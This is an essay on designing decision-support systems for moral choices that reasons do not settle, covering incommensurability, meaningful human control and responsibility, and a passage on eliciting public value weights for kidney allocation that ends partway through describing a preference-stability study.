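# Designing decision-support systems for moral choices that reasons do not settle

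## What it means for moral reasons not to settle a choice

A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the decision. Many such systems produce a score or a ranking. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a possible rule for allocating donated livers that ranks every patient on a national list by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. A small penalty lets a liver travel far to reach a very sick patient, while a large one keeps it close and shortens its time in transit. Whoever sets the penalty makes a moral judgement about how to weigh fairness between regions against the risks of transport, and the rule then always ranks some patient first.

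That is fine if the moral reasons fix how large the penalty ought to be, but sometimes they may not. In an underdetermined choice, the relevant reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good, so a formula that always selects one option gives an answer the reasons do not support. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, complains that people who want software to respond to human moral reasons (the "tracking" condition) have hardly discussed this possibility. Philosophers of value have discussed it for decades, mostly under the name "incommensurability", and a standard example comes from occupied France.

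### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a pupil who asked him for advice during the war. The pupil wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father leaned towards collaboration and was quarrelling with his mother, who lived alone with the pupil and had no other consolation. He could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or stay and help his mother to live.

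Sartre's student was certain to help his mother if he stayed, but he would help only one person. Going to fight would serve a whole nation but might come to nothing, because he could be stuck indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office in Algiers. In Sartre's account, neither Christian charity nor Kant's ethics settles the choice. Charity requires the student to love his neighbour, but doesn't specify whether that neighbour is his mother or the patriot. Kant's rule forbids treating people merely as means, but staying risks using the people who fight on his behalf, and leaving risks using his mother. The student hoped that the strength of his feelings would tell him what to do, but he could learn how much he loved his mother only by staying with her, so that love could not be his reason for staying. Asking for advice would not settle the choice either,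 because a man who consults a priest of the resistance rather than a collaborating one already knows roughly what he will hear. Sartre told the student, "You are free, therefore choose".

Sartre concluded from this that no general ethics can show anyone what to do. Later philosophers have used the case for a narrower purpose, and they have altered it. Sartre's student has serious doubts about the facts, whereas Wang's student has well-informed estimates of what he could contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, and he still finds neither option better. This change is essential because if the student lacked only information, he would need a better forecast, and the philosophy of value would not help him.

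### Better, worse, equal, or none of these

Nobody can say which of two options is better without some standard in view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* accordingly describes a comparison as a relation with three places: A against B with respect to V. Ruth Chang, an Oxford philosopher whose work runs through this whole debate, calls V the "covering consideration". Change it and the result can change. With respect to certainty of effect, staying beats leaving; with respect to the number of people served, leaving beats staying. Neither result helps the student much, because he wants to know what he ought to do with every moral reason counted, his duties as a son and the honour of his country included. (Some standards do not apply at all, as when someone tries to compare the number four with the colour blue for tastiness. Nobody with a decision to make needs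 to worry about those.)

When we compare two things by length, either one is longer or they are equally long, and the same holds for weight and age. Decision theorists build this assumption into their models as an axiom called Completeness, which says that either one of any two options is better or they are equally good. The usual argument against extending this assumption to moral value is the small-improvement test. If slightly improving one of two options does not make it better than the other, the two were not equally good to begin with.

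1. With every moral reason counted, staying is not better than leaving, and leaving is not better than staying.
2. Suppose, then, that the two are equally good.
3. Improve leaving slightly. The student hears of a somewhat safer route to England, or of a post in which he could contribute a little more. Leaving with this improvement is plainly better than leaving without it.
4. Whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other as well. So the improved version of leaving would have to be better than staying.
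5. It is not. The student who hears of the safer route is as torn as he was before.
6. So the supposition in step 2 was false, and the options are neither better, nor worse, nor equal.

Two bags of sugar in perfect balance behave differently, since a pinch more in either pan tips the scale. This reasoning is older than the philosophical debate. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz, the legal and moral philosopher, made it the "mark of incommensurability" in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using the example of a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

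The word "slightly" matters because a large enough change in the circumstances settles the choice. John Broome, a moral philosopher who contributes a chapter to Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), varies only the option of leaving. At one extreme, the journey is easy, the student is likely to help greatly in liberating France, and leaving is definitely better. At the other, the journey is very dangerous and will probably fail, and staying is definitely better. The zone where neither option is definitely better lies between these extremes. So the clash between filial and patriotic duty does not make every choice between them underdetermined.

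Steps 1 and 5 are judgements about the case, and the test is only as reliable as those judgements. The student's anguish is not good evidence for them. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and her options may well be equally bad. James Griffin, another philosopher of value, warned that people mistake irreplaceability for incommensurability. A gain can be clearly larger than a loss and still not replace what was lost. An underdetermined choice can also be trivial, as in Wang's example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings.

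### What "incommensurable" can mean

Chang (2013) remarks in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have used the word "incommensurability" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Three of these ideas matter to system designers because each has different consequences for what a system can output.

The oldest idea is the lack of a common unit. According to tradition, the Pythagoreans, a philosophical movement of the sixth century BC, discovered that no ratio of whole numbers equals the ratio of a square's side to its diagonal. The two lines have no common unit in that sense, yet the diagonal is clearly longer. Moral values can also lack a common unit and still be ranked. Suppose the student would almost certainly die on the road to England without helping anyone. Staying is then clearly better, though nobody has a unit that measures both a mother's comfort and the defence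 of France. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, splits what she calls the standard view of value into two claims: that a scale of units can always measure the difference between items ranked on a cardinal scale, and that every ranking uses only "better", "worse" and "equally good". Someone can reject the first claim and accept the second.

Underdetermination occurs when one option is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the other, as in the student's case when the journey is tolerable but uncertain. Raz calls this "incommensurability", Broome calls it "incommensurateness", and Chang and Wang call such cases or choices "hard".

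Complete incomparability is a stronger condition, under which no positive relation holds between the options on the standard in question. Raz's proposed example is a person who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz attributes the indignation to the fact that, in his view, refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of having a companion. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than the money, because then everyone who took the money would be acting against reason. He thinks people who do weigh the two have made themselves incapable of that relationship, though the kind of life they have chosen may be fulfilling in other ways. Every incomparable pair is underdetermined, but one of the main disputes between Raz and Chang is whether every underdetermined pair is incomparable.

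### Why several values make this likely

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which cannot all be reduced to one. Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern discussion to the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who suggested in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" that the incompatibility of different kinds of liberty might be a clash between absolute and incommensurable values. Raz shifted attention from values to valuable options, which is the more useful focus here because a person chooses an option, and every option carries some mixture of values. The Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick found that duty and self-interest rest on different basic principles, and that two such principles are enough for a conflict without a common scale.

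Pluralism makes underdetermination likely. When each of two options does better on a different value, one is better overall only if its gain on one value makes up for its loss on the other, and judging that requires some rate of exchange between the values. If both values were ultimately amounts of a single thing, such as happiness, those amounts would supply the rate, but pluralists cannot appeal to such a thing. They may still believe that reason fixes a rate in every case, but Andersson and Herlitz put the burden of proof on anyone who says so, which seems fair.

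Still, pluralism does not entail underdetermination. One option may be better on every value, or so much better on one that nothing else matters, as in Wang's comparison of preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake. Griffin described what he called trumping, in which even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A pluralist who believes in trumping will get verdicts in just the cases where others expect none. In another of Wang's examples, a shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, although apples and oranges remain different in kind. Whether the two bundles tie or are underdetermined depends on the shopper's preferences between bundles. Underdetermination does not entail pluralism either, because a single value may have both quality and quantity, as John Stuart Mill thought pleasure did,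 and two pleasures might then be impossible to rank. A designer who counts the objectives in a system therefore learns little about how many of its choices are underdetermined.

### The rival explanations

Raz gives the simplest explanation. The ranking of options by value has gaps, and the student's two options cannot be compared because they fall on either side of one. This explanation takes the result of the small-improvement test at face value, and the spouse example supports it independently. If some relationships exist only among people who refuse certain comparisons, gaps are part of ordinary life. Raz also holds that the student can justifiably choose either option, because there are good reasons for each. Chang objects that the spouse example makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. Broome's range of journeys shows a more general difficulty. Leaving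 is better when the journey is easy, but if the journey gets harder in tiny steps, at some step a trivial change makes two comparable options impossible to compare.

*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) turns that difficulty into an argument for a fourth positive relation, "on a par", beside "better", "worse" and "equally good". Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with somebody plainly worse than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, since he is worse. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is better and they are not equal, they must stand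 in some further relation. On this view, the student's options are on a par, which means that they differ in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of moral worth.

The argument has the same form as an ancient puzzle. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something that is not a heap, yet nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning relies in the same way on the vagueness of "is comparable with", and that her defence of the phrase as precise fails. Parity might still exist even if her argument for it fails, but anyone who believes in it would then need another reason to.

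Broome thinks that vagueness explains the whole phenomenon. Some men are definitely bald, some definitely are not, and for those in between it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they are bald. Broome analyses this with "sharpenings", the precise meanings that a vague word could take. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. He says that "better" is vague in the same way. On some sharpenings leaving is better than staying, and on others staying is better than leaving, so neither is definitely better. He once supported this view with a "collapsing principle", which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts that the principle fails in some cases, and rests his argument mainly on a story about two days.

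On Monday the student can stay or leave by a reasonably safe route, and he stays. By Tuesday the safe route has closed. He can stay or leave by a more dangerous route, and he leaves. Neither choice looks wrong on its own, but he has ended up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. If the options are underdetermined in some way other than vagueness, Broome can find no convincing account on which the student must have made a mistake. Vagueness does provide such an account, because on any sharpening, either the safe journey is better than staying, which makes Monday's choice wrong, or staying is better than the dangerous journey, which makes Tuesday's choice wrong. So it is definitely true that one of his choices was wrong, even if we can't say which.

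Chang, who also has a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz, denies that there was a mistake. She thinks the freedom to change direction, at some loss, is exactly what hard cases allow people in their lives. I think her other objection to the vagueness view is stronger.

If a man is borderline bald, deciding to call him bald settles whether he counts as bald, because the only open question was how to use the word. But if a teacher cannot rank two very different finger paintings for beauty, declaring one more beautiful leaves open how they compare. The teacher's difficulty therefore does not come from a vague word, because a decision about the word should then have resolved it.

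The two philosophers are closer on practical advice than this suggests. Broome finds it intuitively wrong to tell the student on Tuesday that he must now stay because he stayed on Monday. The vagueness view also doesn't depend on Broome's arguments. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends it without the collapsing principle, as an explanation of most of the puzzling features of these cases. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) doubts that anyone has to choose between the vagueness view and its rival, and builds a formal model in which value comparisons can be vague and can also be incommensurable in several other ways.

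That model belongs to a fourth explanation, which starts from the preferences that reason allows. One option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are on a par if a person may prefer either. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, represent a comparison by the whole class of permissible preference orderings, which allows for degrees. If reason allowed a hundred orderings of the student's options and ninety-nine put leaving first, leaving would be almost better than staying. If only fifty did, it would not be close to better. This is useful because the verdict "neither better nor equal" hides such differences. The approach also suits software, which can repeat a comparison under each permissible way of weighing the values.

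Everything then depends on which orderings are permissible, and Broome objects to Rabinowicz's earlier work on this point. A person may prefer staying to the safe journey, and may prefer the dangerous journey to staying, but may not hold both preferences together. The safe journey is better than the dangerous one, so the three preferences would form a circle. Rabinowicz defines "better" through permissible preferences, so he cannot rule out the circle by appealing to what is better. He can say that to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more strongly, and that preferences in this sense cannot form a circle at any one time. Broome answers that the student may have changed his mind overnight. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, object that using the degrees to avoid a well-known paradox about the value of large populations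 has serious drawbacks. Their objection is to that use of the theory and largely does not affect its account of a choice like the student's.

A minority deny that the choice is underdetermined. They think that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the student cannot tell which. The best argument for this view is that it keeps the logic of comparison simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers take it to be a matter of logic that when two things are compared for any quality, including goodness, one must have at least as much of it as the other. The usual objection is that full information would not help. Wang's student knows what each option would bring about and is still stuck, and Andersson and Herlitz doubt that asking friends or experts would help him. But he could know the consequences and still not know how much they matter. Wang rejects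 the minority view without arguing against it, and the student's story does not refute it.

An adviser does not need to wait for this dispute to be resolved. If the student's options are incomparable, on a par or ranked differently by permissible orderings, no option is better than the others. If "better" is vague, no option is definitely better, and if the minority is right, one option is better but nobody knows which. On any of these accounts, it would be an overstatement for software to present "leave" as the conclusion of his moral reasons.

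### Four causes of a missing verdict

A verdict can also be missing for reasons other than underdetermination. Wang distinguishes hard choices from moral disagreement and from moral uncertainty, which is not knowing which moral view is correct, and argues that hard choices can persist after people have dealt with both. Missing facts are another cause. Sartre's original story mixes several of these. The student does not know whether he will ever reach the fighting. He also wavers between a morality of personal devotion and one of wider scope, which looks like moral uncertainty. Yet he could become certain that the correct morality includes both duties and still find that they do not settle his choice.

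The causes need to be distinguished because a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, a vote can end a disagreement about what to do without supplying any missing facts, and an accurate forecast does not resolve a disagreement about what matters. Defenders of the minority view would not accept underdetermination as a separate cause, and would attribute the student's remaining difficulty to some kind of ignorance.

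| Cause | How it looks in the student's case | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | He does not know whether he would reach England or end up in an office. | Investigation and better forecasts, though some facts arrive only after the decision. |
| Moral uncertainty | He does not know whether a morality of personal devotion or one of wider scope is correct. | Moral argument or reflection that shows which view is correct. A rule for acting under uncertainty lets him act but leaves him uncertain. |
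| Disagreement between people | His mother is sure that he should stay, and a comrade is sure that he should go. | Persuasion. A vote or an authority can fix what happens while the disagreement continues. |
| Underdetermination | He knows the facts, holds one moral view and has nobody to argue with, and still neither option is better and they are not equal. | No further fact or argument about the same options. A large enough change in the options can, and so, on some accounts, can his own commitment to one of them or a decision to make "better" more precise. |

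## What a decision-support system is asked to track

If moral reasons do not settle the student's choice, it is unclear what software that responds to those reasons should tell him. The demand for such software comes from a debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many scholars and policy-makers in that debate agreed on a principle of "meaningful human control", under which people should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them, but they lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and hoped to extend it to cars and healthcare.

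They do not think putting a person somewhere in the process is enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has some influence over a weapon, but too little to be fairly blamed for the result.

### From responsible people to responsible systems

The theory adapts an older one about individuals. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked how much control someone needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. They set two conditions on the process that leads to the action. First, the process must respond to reasons, which means that in a wide enough range of circumstances the person would recognise strong reasons and act on them. An agoraphobic may accept that somebody in the street needing help is a reason to go outside, and still be unable to go. Second, the process must be the person's own, unlike that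 of a brainwashing victim, who may respond very well to reasons that are someone else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they apply both conditions to it. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". They borrow the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which someone knows a fact only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that correctly separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A correct output therefore does not prove tracking, which depends on how the output would have changed if the relevant facts and reasons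 had been different.

The tracing condition adapts the idea of ownership. It requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

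The two philosophers use "system" to mean a machine and the people, rules and institutions around it. A doctor who uses a program is therefore part of the system, and her judgement can make up for something the program misses. Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the attack is unlawful but still under the commander's control.

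### Where tracking runs out

Kozlovski divides tracking into three tasks: identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them against each other, and settling on an output based on the result. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational depends on how the reasons for it compare with the reasons for the alternatives. On this view, a rational person chooses the better option, and can pick either at random if two are equally good.

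1. A system satisfies the tracking condition only if it bases its output on the overall balance of the relevant moral reasons.
2. In an underdetermined choice, that balance does not put any option ahead. It does not show that the options are equal either, which would justify a random pick.
3. So a system that selects one option in such a choice must rely on something other than the balance of reasons.
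4. Underdetermined choices are common.
5. So nobody has fully explained how to build a system that tracks reasons until they have said what it should do in these choices.

Step 4 has the least support. Kozlovski's examples range from choosing coffee or tea to choosing an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain, yet he leaves proof from real cases to future research. The conclusion follows from a weaker claim than his, though, because even if underdetermined choices came up only occasionally in a transplant ward, the designers would still have to decide what the software does with them.

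He then examines three proposals for making the tracking condition usable. All three came from researchers at Delft University of Technology, where he also works, and they often had automated cars in mind. (*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a Delft doctoral dissertation, continues work on that application.) None of the three proposals was designed to deal with underdetermination, so the useful question is whether any of them does so anyway.

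### Three ways to decide which reasons count

Veluwenkamp (2022) wants systems to track normative reasons, which are facts that really count in favour of an action. Motivating reasons are the beliefs and desires that a person acts on, and they can be mistaken. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control gets much of its plausibility from theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, and that those theories must be about normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks control because he or she cannot act on the good reasons to stop.

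Kozlovski doubts that systems should always ignore motives. If a gambling addict tells his car to drive to a casino, where he plans to lose his child's college fund, it is not obvious that the car should refuse. But his main objection is that removing the bad reasons does not rank the good ones. Raz's choice between law and the clarinet has good reasons on both sides, and so does the student's choice. Ignoring motives may even make the designer's task harder, because a settled wish to play the clarinet would give the software something definite to follow, and the normative reasons may not.

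A second way to limit the reasons is to fix the situations in which a system may operate. Engineers already define an "operational design domain" for automated driving, a set of road and traffic conditions outside which a human driver is responsible. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) adds a moral domain, which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can injure someone, but its proper use is to drive nails. For a car, the moral domain might include safety, shorter journeys and more independence for older people. On Kozlovski's interpretation, it could forbid driving across lawns except in emergencies. It could also exclude all reasons about the passenger's choice of destination, which would deal with the case of the gambler.

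A boundary of this kind rules out some options and considerations but does not rank those that remain, so the choice between two permitted options can still be underdetermined. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect tensions between the reasons in the domain. They also say that its edges will stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and nobody can quantify the relevant elements. They therefore propose that people, not the software, should decide when to depart from the boundaries. A designer could go further and place underdetermined choices outside the domain for a person to handle, but the system would then need a way to detect them.

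The most elaborate proposal, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019), is a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. One action can have many explanations at once. A car turns right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, because she plans to go home, and because she wants an early night so that she will do well at work. "Proximal" reasons, like the intention to turn, are simple and close in time to the behaviour. "Distal" reasons, like plans, values and the norms of a society, are more complex and usually further from it.

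Kozlovski quotes a simple rule they build on this scale: respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their illustration, Lucy wants to drive, so the car hands her the controls. A few minutes later, its sensors detect that she is not slowing down for an obstruction. Her wish to drive now conflicts with safety, a more distal reason, so the car takes back control.

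He objects that a "proximity value" for each reason would presuppose a unit that may not exist. If the values were scores of moral importance, every pair of reasons would be ranked or tied, and underdetermination would disappear only because the designers had invented the numbers. This objection is too hasty as a criticism of the scale itself. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain proximity in terms of time and complexity, and they say that only the relative position of the reasons matters, which requires an ordering but not a common unit.

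The simpler reason the scale fails is that the student's duty to his mother and his duty to his country are both general norms, so neither is clearly more distal and the rule does not choose between them. Even if one were slightly more distal, that would not be a moral reason to follow it. Safety should override Lucy's wish to drive because a collision could kill someone, not because safety is more distal.

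### The mutiny

Kozlovski uses a military example to show why better calculation would not help. Some soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, poor conditions or extended service. Commanders in history have responded to mutinies with everything from negotiation to executions. The officer in charge has to consider what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and trade justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski hopes his readers will find it absurd for a programmer to give each factor a precise weight and compute the ideal response, because several responses are valid and no calculation can show that one of them is best.

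The example is persuasive but proves less than he wants. Commanders' different responses do not show that all of them acted acceptably, since some of the executions may have been wrong. Some of the officer's difficulty is also factual, such as not knowing whether a concession now would encourage another mutiny next month. We can isolate underdetermination by supposing that the officer knows the consequences and is choosing between a general pardon with immediate payment of the wages and a fair trial of the ringleaders. We can then apply the small-improvement test by paying the wages a day sooner. If the officer is still torn and has no reason to think that a mistake explains it, a precise total for each option would misrepresent the choice.

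Software could still help this officer by showing that shooting every tenth soldier is worse than either remaining option, and by working out what would be lost under each of those two. Kozlovski's example counts against software that presents one response as the best, but not against all software that weighs reasons.

### Who is responsible for the choice

The tracing condition is about responsibility, a word with several meanings. Kozlovski separates three of them with the story of Herbert, an executive who has the final say over hiring. Herbert offers a job to Abigail and rejects April, who complains of ethnic discrimination, and a panel concludes that he was responsible. The panel could mean that Herbert deserves blame or a penalty (accountability), that he is the person who can explain or justify the decision (answerability), or that the decision expresses his own values and so reveals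 him as someone who discriminates (attributability).

In a variation that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, Herbert rejects April because a program recommended it. The program is biased against Black women and gives no explanation, but it is accredited, so Herbert reasonably trusts it. He did not know that he was discriminating, he cannot say why the program ranked April low, and the bias is not his, so he is not directly responsible in any of the three senses. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap" if nobody else is properly responsible either.

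The usual remedy is for the program to explain its recommendation. Baum and colleagues want it to show which pieces of information counted for or against the recommendation and how strong each reason was. But in an underdetermined choice, there may be no true figure for the strength of a reason, and a program that prints one would then give the user false precision. Kozlovski thinks accountability can perhaps survive this, because it mainly requires that the decision did not rest on bad reasons. If Herbert could see that April's ethnicity had lowered her score, he could reject the advice, and people could blame him if he did not.

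Answerability is harder to preserve. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning program that recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear and gives the banana's creaminess as its reason. The user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness, and the program says no. It also denies that soft fruits are better than crunchy ones, and it agrees that the pear's sweetness is a reason to choose the pear. It repeats that it selected the banana simply because the banana is creamy, and the user gives up.

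Every statement in that exchange could be true, but "the banana is creamy" only describes something good about the banana. The user wanted to know why the program had selected it over the pear. Given the same fruits and the same reasons, the program could have selected the pear and cited its sweetness. A consideration that is present whichever fruit the program selects cannot explain why it selected one over the other.

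The stakes are higher for a doctor whose software recommends giving an organ to patient A over patient B. If she tells B's family that A is younger, they can reply that B has more children or is in better health. When the choice is underdetermined, no list of A's advantages will show that A had the stronger claim. Kozlovski concludes that the doctor would need clear and detailed information about the trade-offs the designers built into the software.

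No reason makes patient A the better choice, so a human adviser could not find one either. To explain the choice truthfully, the system has to state that the reasons permitted choosing either patient and identify what decided between them, such as a weight that the hospital's ethics committee set in March or a lottery. The doctor can repeat this to the family, who can take their complaint to the committee.

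Attributability requires more, because the values behind a decision must be those of the person who makes it. If the doctor endorses a recommendation without access to its value judgements, the decision is only formally hers. Kozlovski adds that people who see several reasonable options may be less inclined to challenge the software, apart from any general tendency to trust machines. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn of a similar problem in hiring, where a manager may have final authority but merely approve whatever the program recommends.

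### Is any permitted option good enough?

A defender of meaningful human control might reply that this is too much to expect of tracking. In an underdetermined choice, reason allows either option. So a system that selects either one has not gone against any moral reason and has nothing further to track.

The original theory partly supports this reply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for "sufficient" responsiveness and expect the required level to vary with the context. Fischer and Ravizza's standard, as Veluwenkamp reports it, is that the process leads to recognition of the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to action on them in some. A system that always selects a permitted option would far exceed that standard. It would never recommend the worse of two options, and if the road to England became deadly, it would switch to advising the student to stay.

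The reply is probably enough for a machine that has to act alone and at once, like a car that must pass an obstacle on the left or the right. It would even cover many single-score methods, which multiply each value by a fixed weight and add up the results. If the weights are a permissible weighting, meaning a rationally allowed way of weighing the values, the option with the highest score is permitted. To that extent, Kozlovski has found a gap in the three proposals but has not shown that the tracking condition is impossible to satisfy.

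Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which should move with the temperature and not with the humidity. When reasons permit several options, however, a system's output depends on something besides those reasons, which can have large effects over many cases. Suppose that a transplant program must choose between two patients a thousand times, and that each time one is younger, the other has waited longer, and reasons do not settle who should get the organ. If the program's weights lean slightly towards youth, the younger patient gets the organ every time. Each allocation is permitted, but a policy under which long waiting never prevails needs its own justification. Consistency might provide one, provided that somebody chose the policy knowingly.

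Permitted choices can also combine badly. In Broome's two-day example, software that selected any permitted option each day could lead the student to turn down the safe journey on the first day and take the dangerous one on the second. Even if that is not a mistake, he might want the software to warn him.

The defender's reply is weakest for software that gives advice, because such software can report that both options are open without selecting either. If it names one, the user will naturally but falsely infer that this option is better, and will lose the chance to make the choice. The reply also does nothing to restore answerability or attributability.

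Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept responsibility for the outcome and cannot blame the coin. A hospital that knowingly adopts a lottery or a fixed weight is in the same position. But the person in their example knows about the toss, whereas a doctor who sees only the output "patient A" does not know that anything other than the patients' claims made the difference.

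Kozlovski leaves the remedy to future research. He mentions Bryce Goodman's proposal that systems make no recommendation in these cases, and Chang's view that a person can create new reasons for an option by committing to it.

### What a designer can check

Whatever the remedy, tracking and tracing already imply some requirements that a designer can check before anyone relies on the system.

1. A document lists the moral reasons that the system takes into account, whose reasons they are, and which reasons the designers excluded.
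2. When a tester makes one option much better or worse in a morally relevant way, the verdict changes accordingly. When the tester changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, the verdict stays the same.
3. The system can distinguish "one option is better" from "the options are equally good", and both of these from "neither is better and they are not equal".
4. Every weight and priority rule has a named person who set it, a stated justification, and a record of the other settings that would have been reasonable.
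5. If the system selects one of several permitted options, its explanation includes the reasons for the rivals and states what decided between them.
6. At least one person understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its effects. The person who makes the decision has the time, information and authority to choose differently.
7. Somebody regularly reviews the underdetermined cases together, and looks for patterns in the selections that nobody intended.

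## Finding out which values count and how much

A designer who wants a stated justification for every weight has to get the weights from somebody. The difficulty of doing this is clear in kidney allocation, where researchers have presented similar cases to members of the public in several ways. In each case, participants decide which of two patients who need a transplant should get the one available kidney.

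### Choosing between two patients

The most common method is pairwise choice, in which people choose between two options. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used it to set priorities in a kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets often tie, and the researchers wanted to use public judgements to break the ties.

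The researchers first asked 100 people on an online work platform to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty people said the policy should consider age, and ten said it should ignore it. Health problems linked to behaviour received 53 mentions in favour, other health problems 44, and dependents 18. The researchers kept the top three attributes. They acknowledge that an open question captures what comes to mind, and their own instructions had used age as an example. People who didn't think of dependents might have counted them if asked.

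Next, 289 other people chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These traits combine into eight profiles, and everyone judged all 28 possible pairs. Respondents picked the young, healthy, light drinker in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%.

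To turn the choices into numbers, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. It gives every profile *i* a score *p*ᵢ and assumes that

P(a respondent chooses *i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

Suppose that 63 people in 100 choose patient *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. If *a* has a score of 1, the best fit gives *b* 0.57 and *c* 0.40. In the survey itself, the top profile scored 1 and the next, the young light drinker with cancer, scored 0.24. These scores reflect how often people chose each patient. Freedman and colleagues point out that they do not mean saving the first patient is four times as important. If everyone thinks one patient's claim is very slightly stronger, everyone will choose that patient, and the gap in scores will be enormous.

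Respondents had never compared saving two patients with saving three. The adapted software therefore first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among the solutions that reach it. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary software matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The adapted software matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one, while the overall rate stayed the same. Most of the difference was among patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types. When the researchers substituted evenly spaced scores in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results hardly changed.

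That last finding is reassuring only for software that breaks ties using a fixed order of profiles. In a points system, the weights on age, health and waiting time determine the order, so a small change in one weight can put a different patient first.

### What one recorded choice shows

A model like this treats every answer as evidence of a preference. Wang objects that someone may come to choose Lisbon over Barcelona in three ways. She may prefer Lisbon. She may find neither city better and pick one arbitrarily because she has to go somewhere. Or she may start without a preference and form one by deliberating. The choice looks the same in each case, so a designer cannot recover her values from the choice alone. If she picked arbitrarily, the designer will infer a weighting she does not hold. If she formed the preference while deliberating, it may be genuine, but it did not exist beforehand.

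Asking people the same question again should help, because people with settled preferences ought to give the same answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, with 60 cases in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the cases came back in every session, with the patients and their attributes in a different order. Three of these had an obvious answer and three were contested. The larger of the two studies recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. In one contested case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in the hours they could work afterwards. Participants chose A in 53% of their answers.

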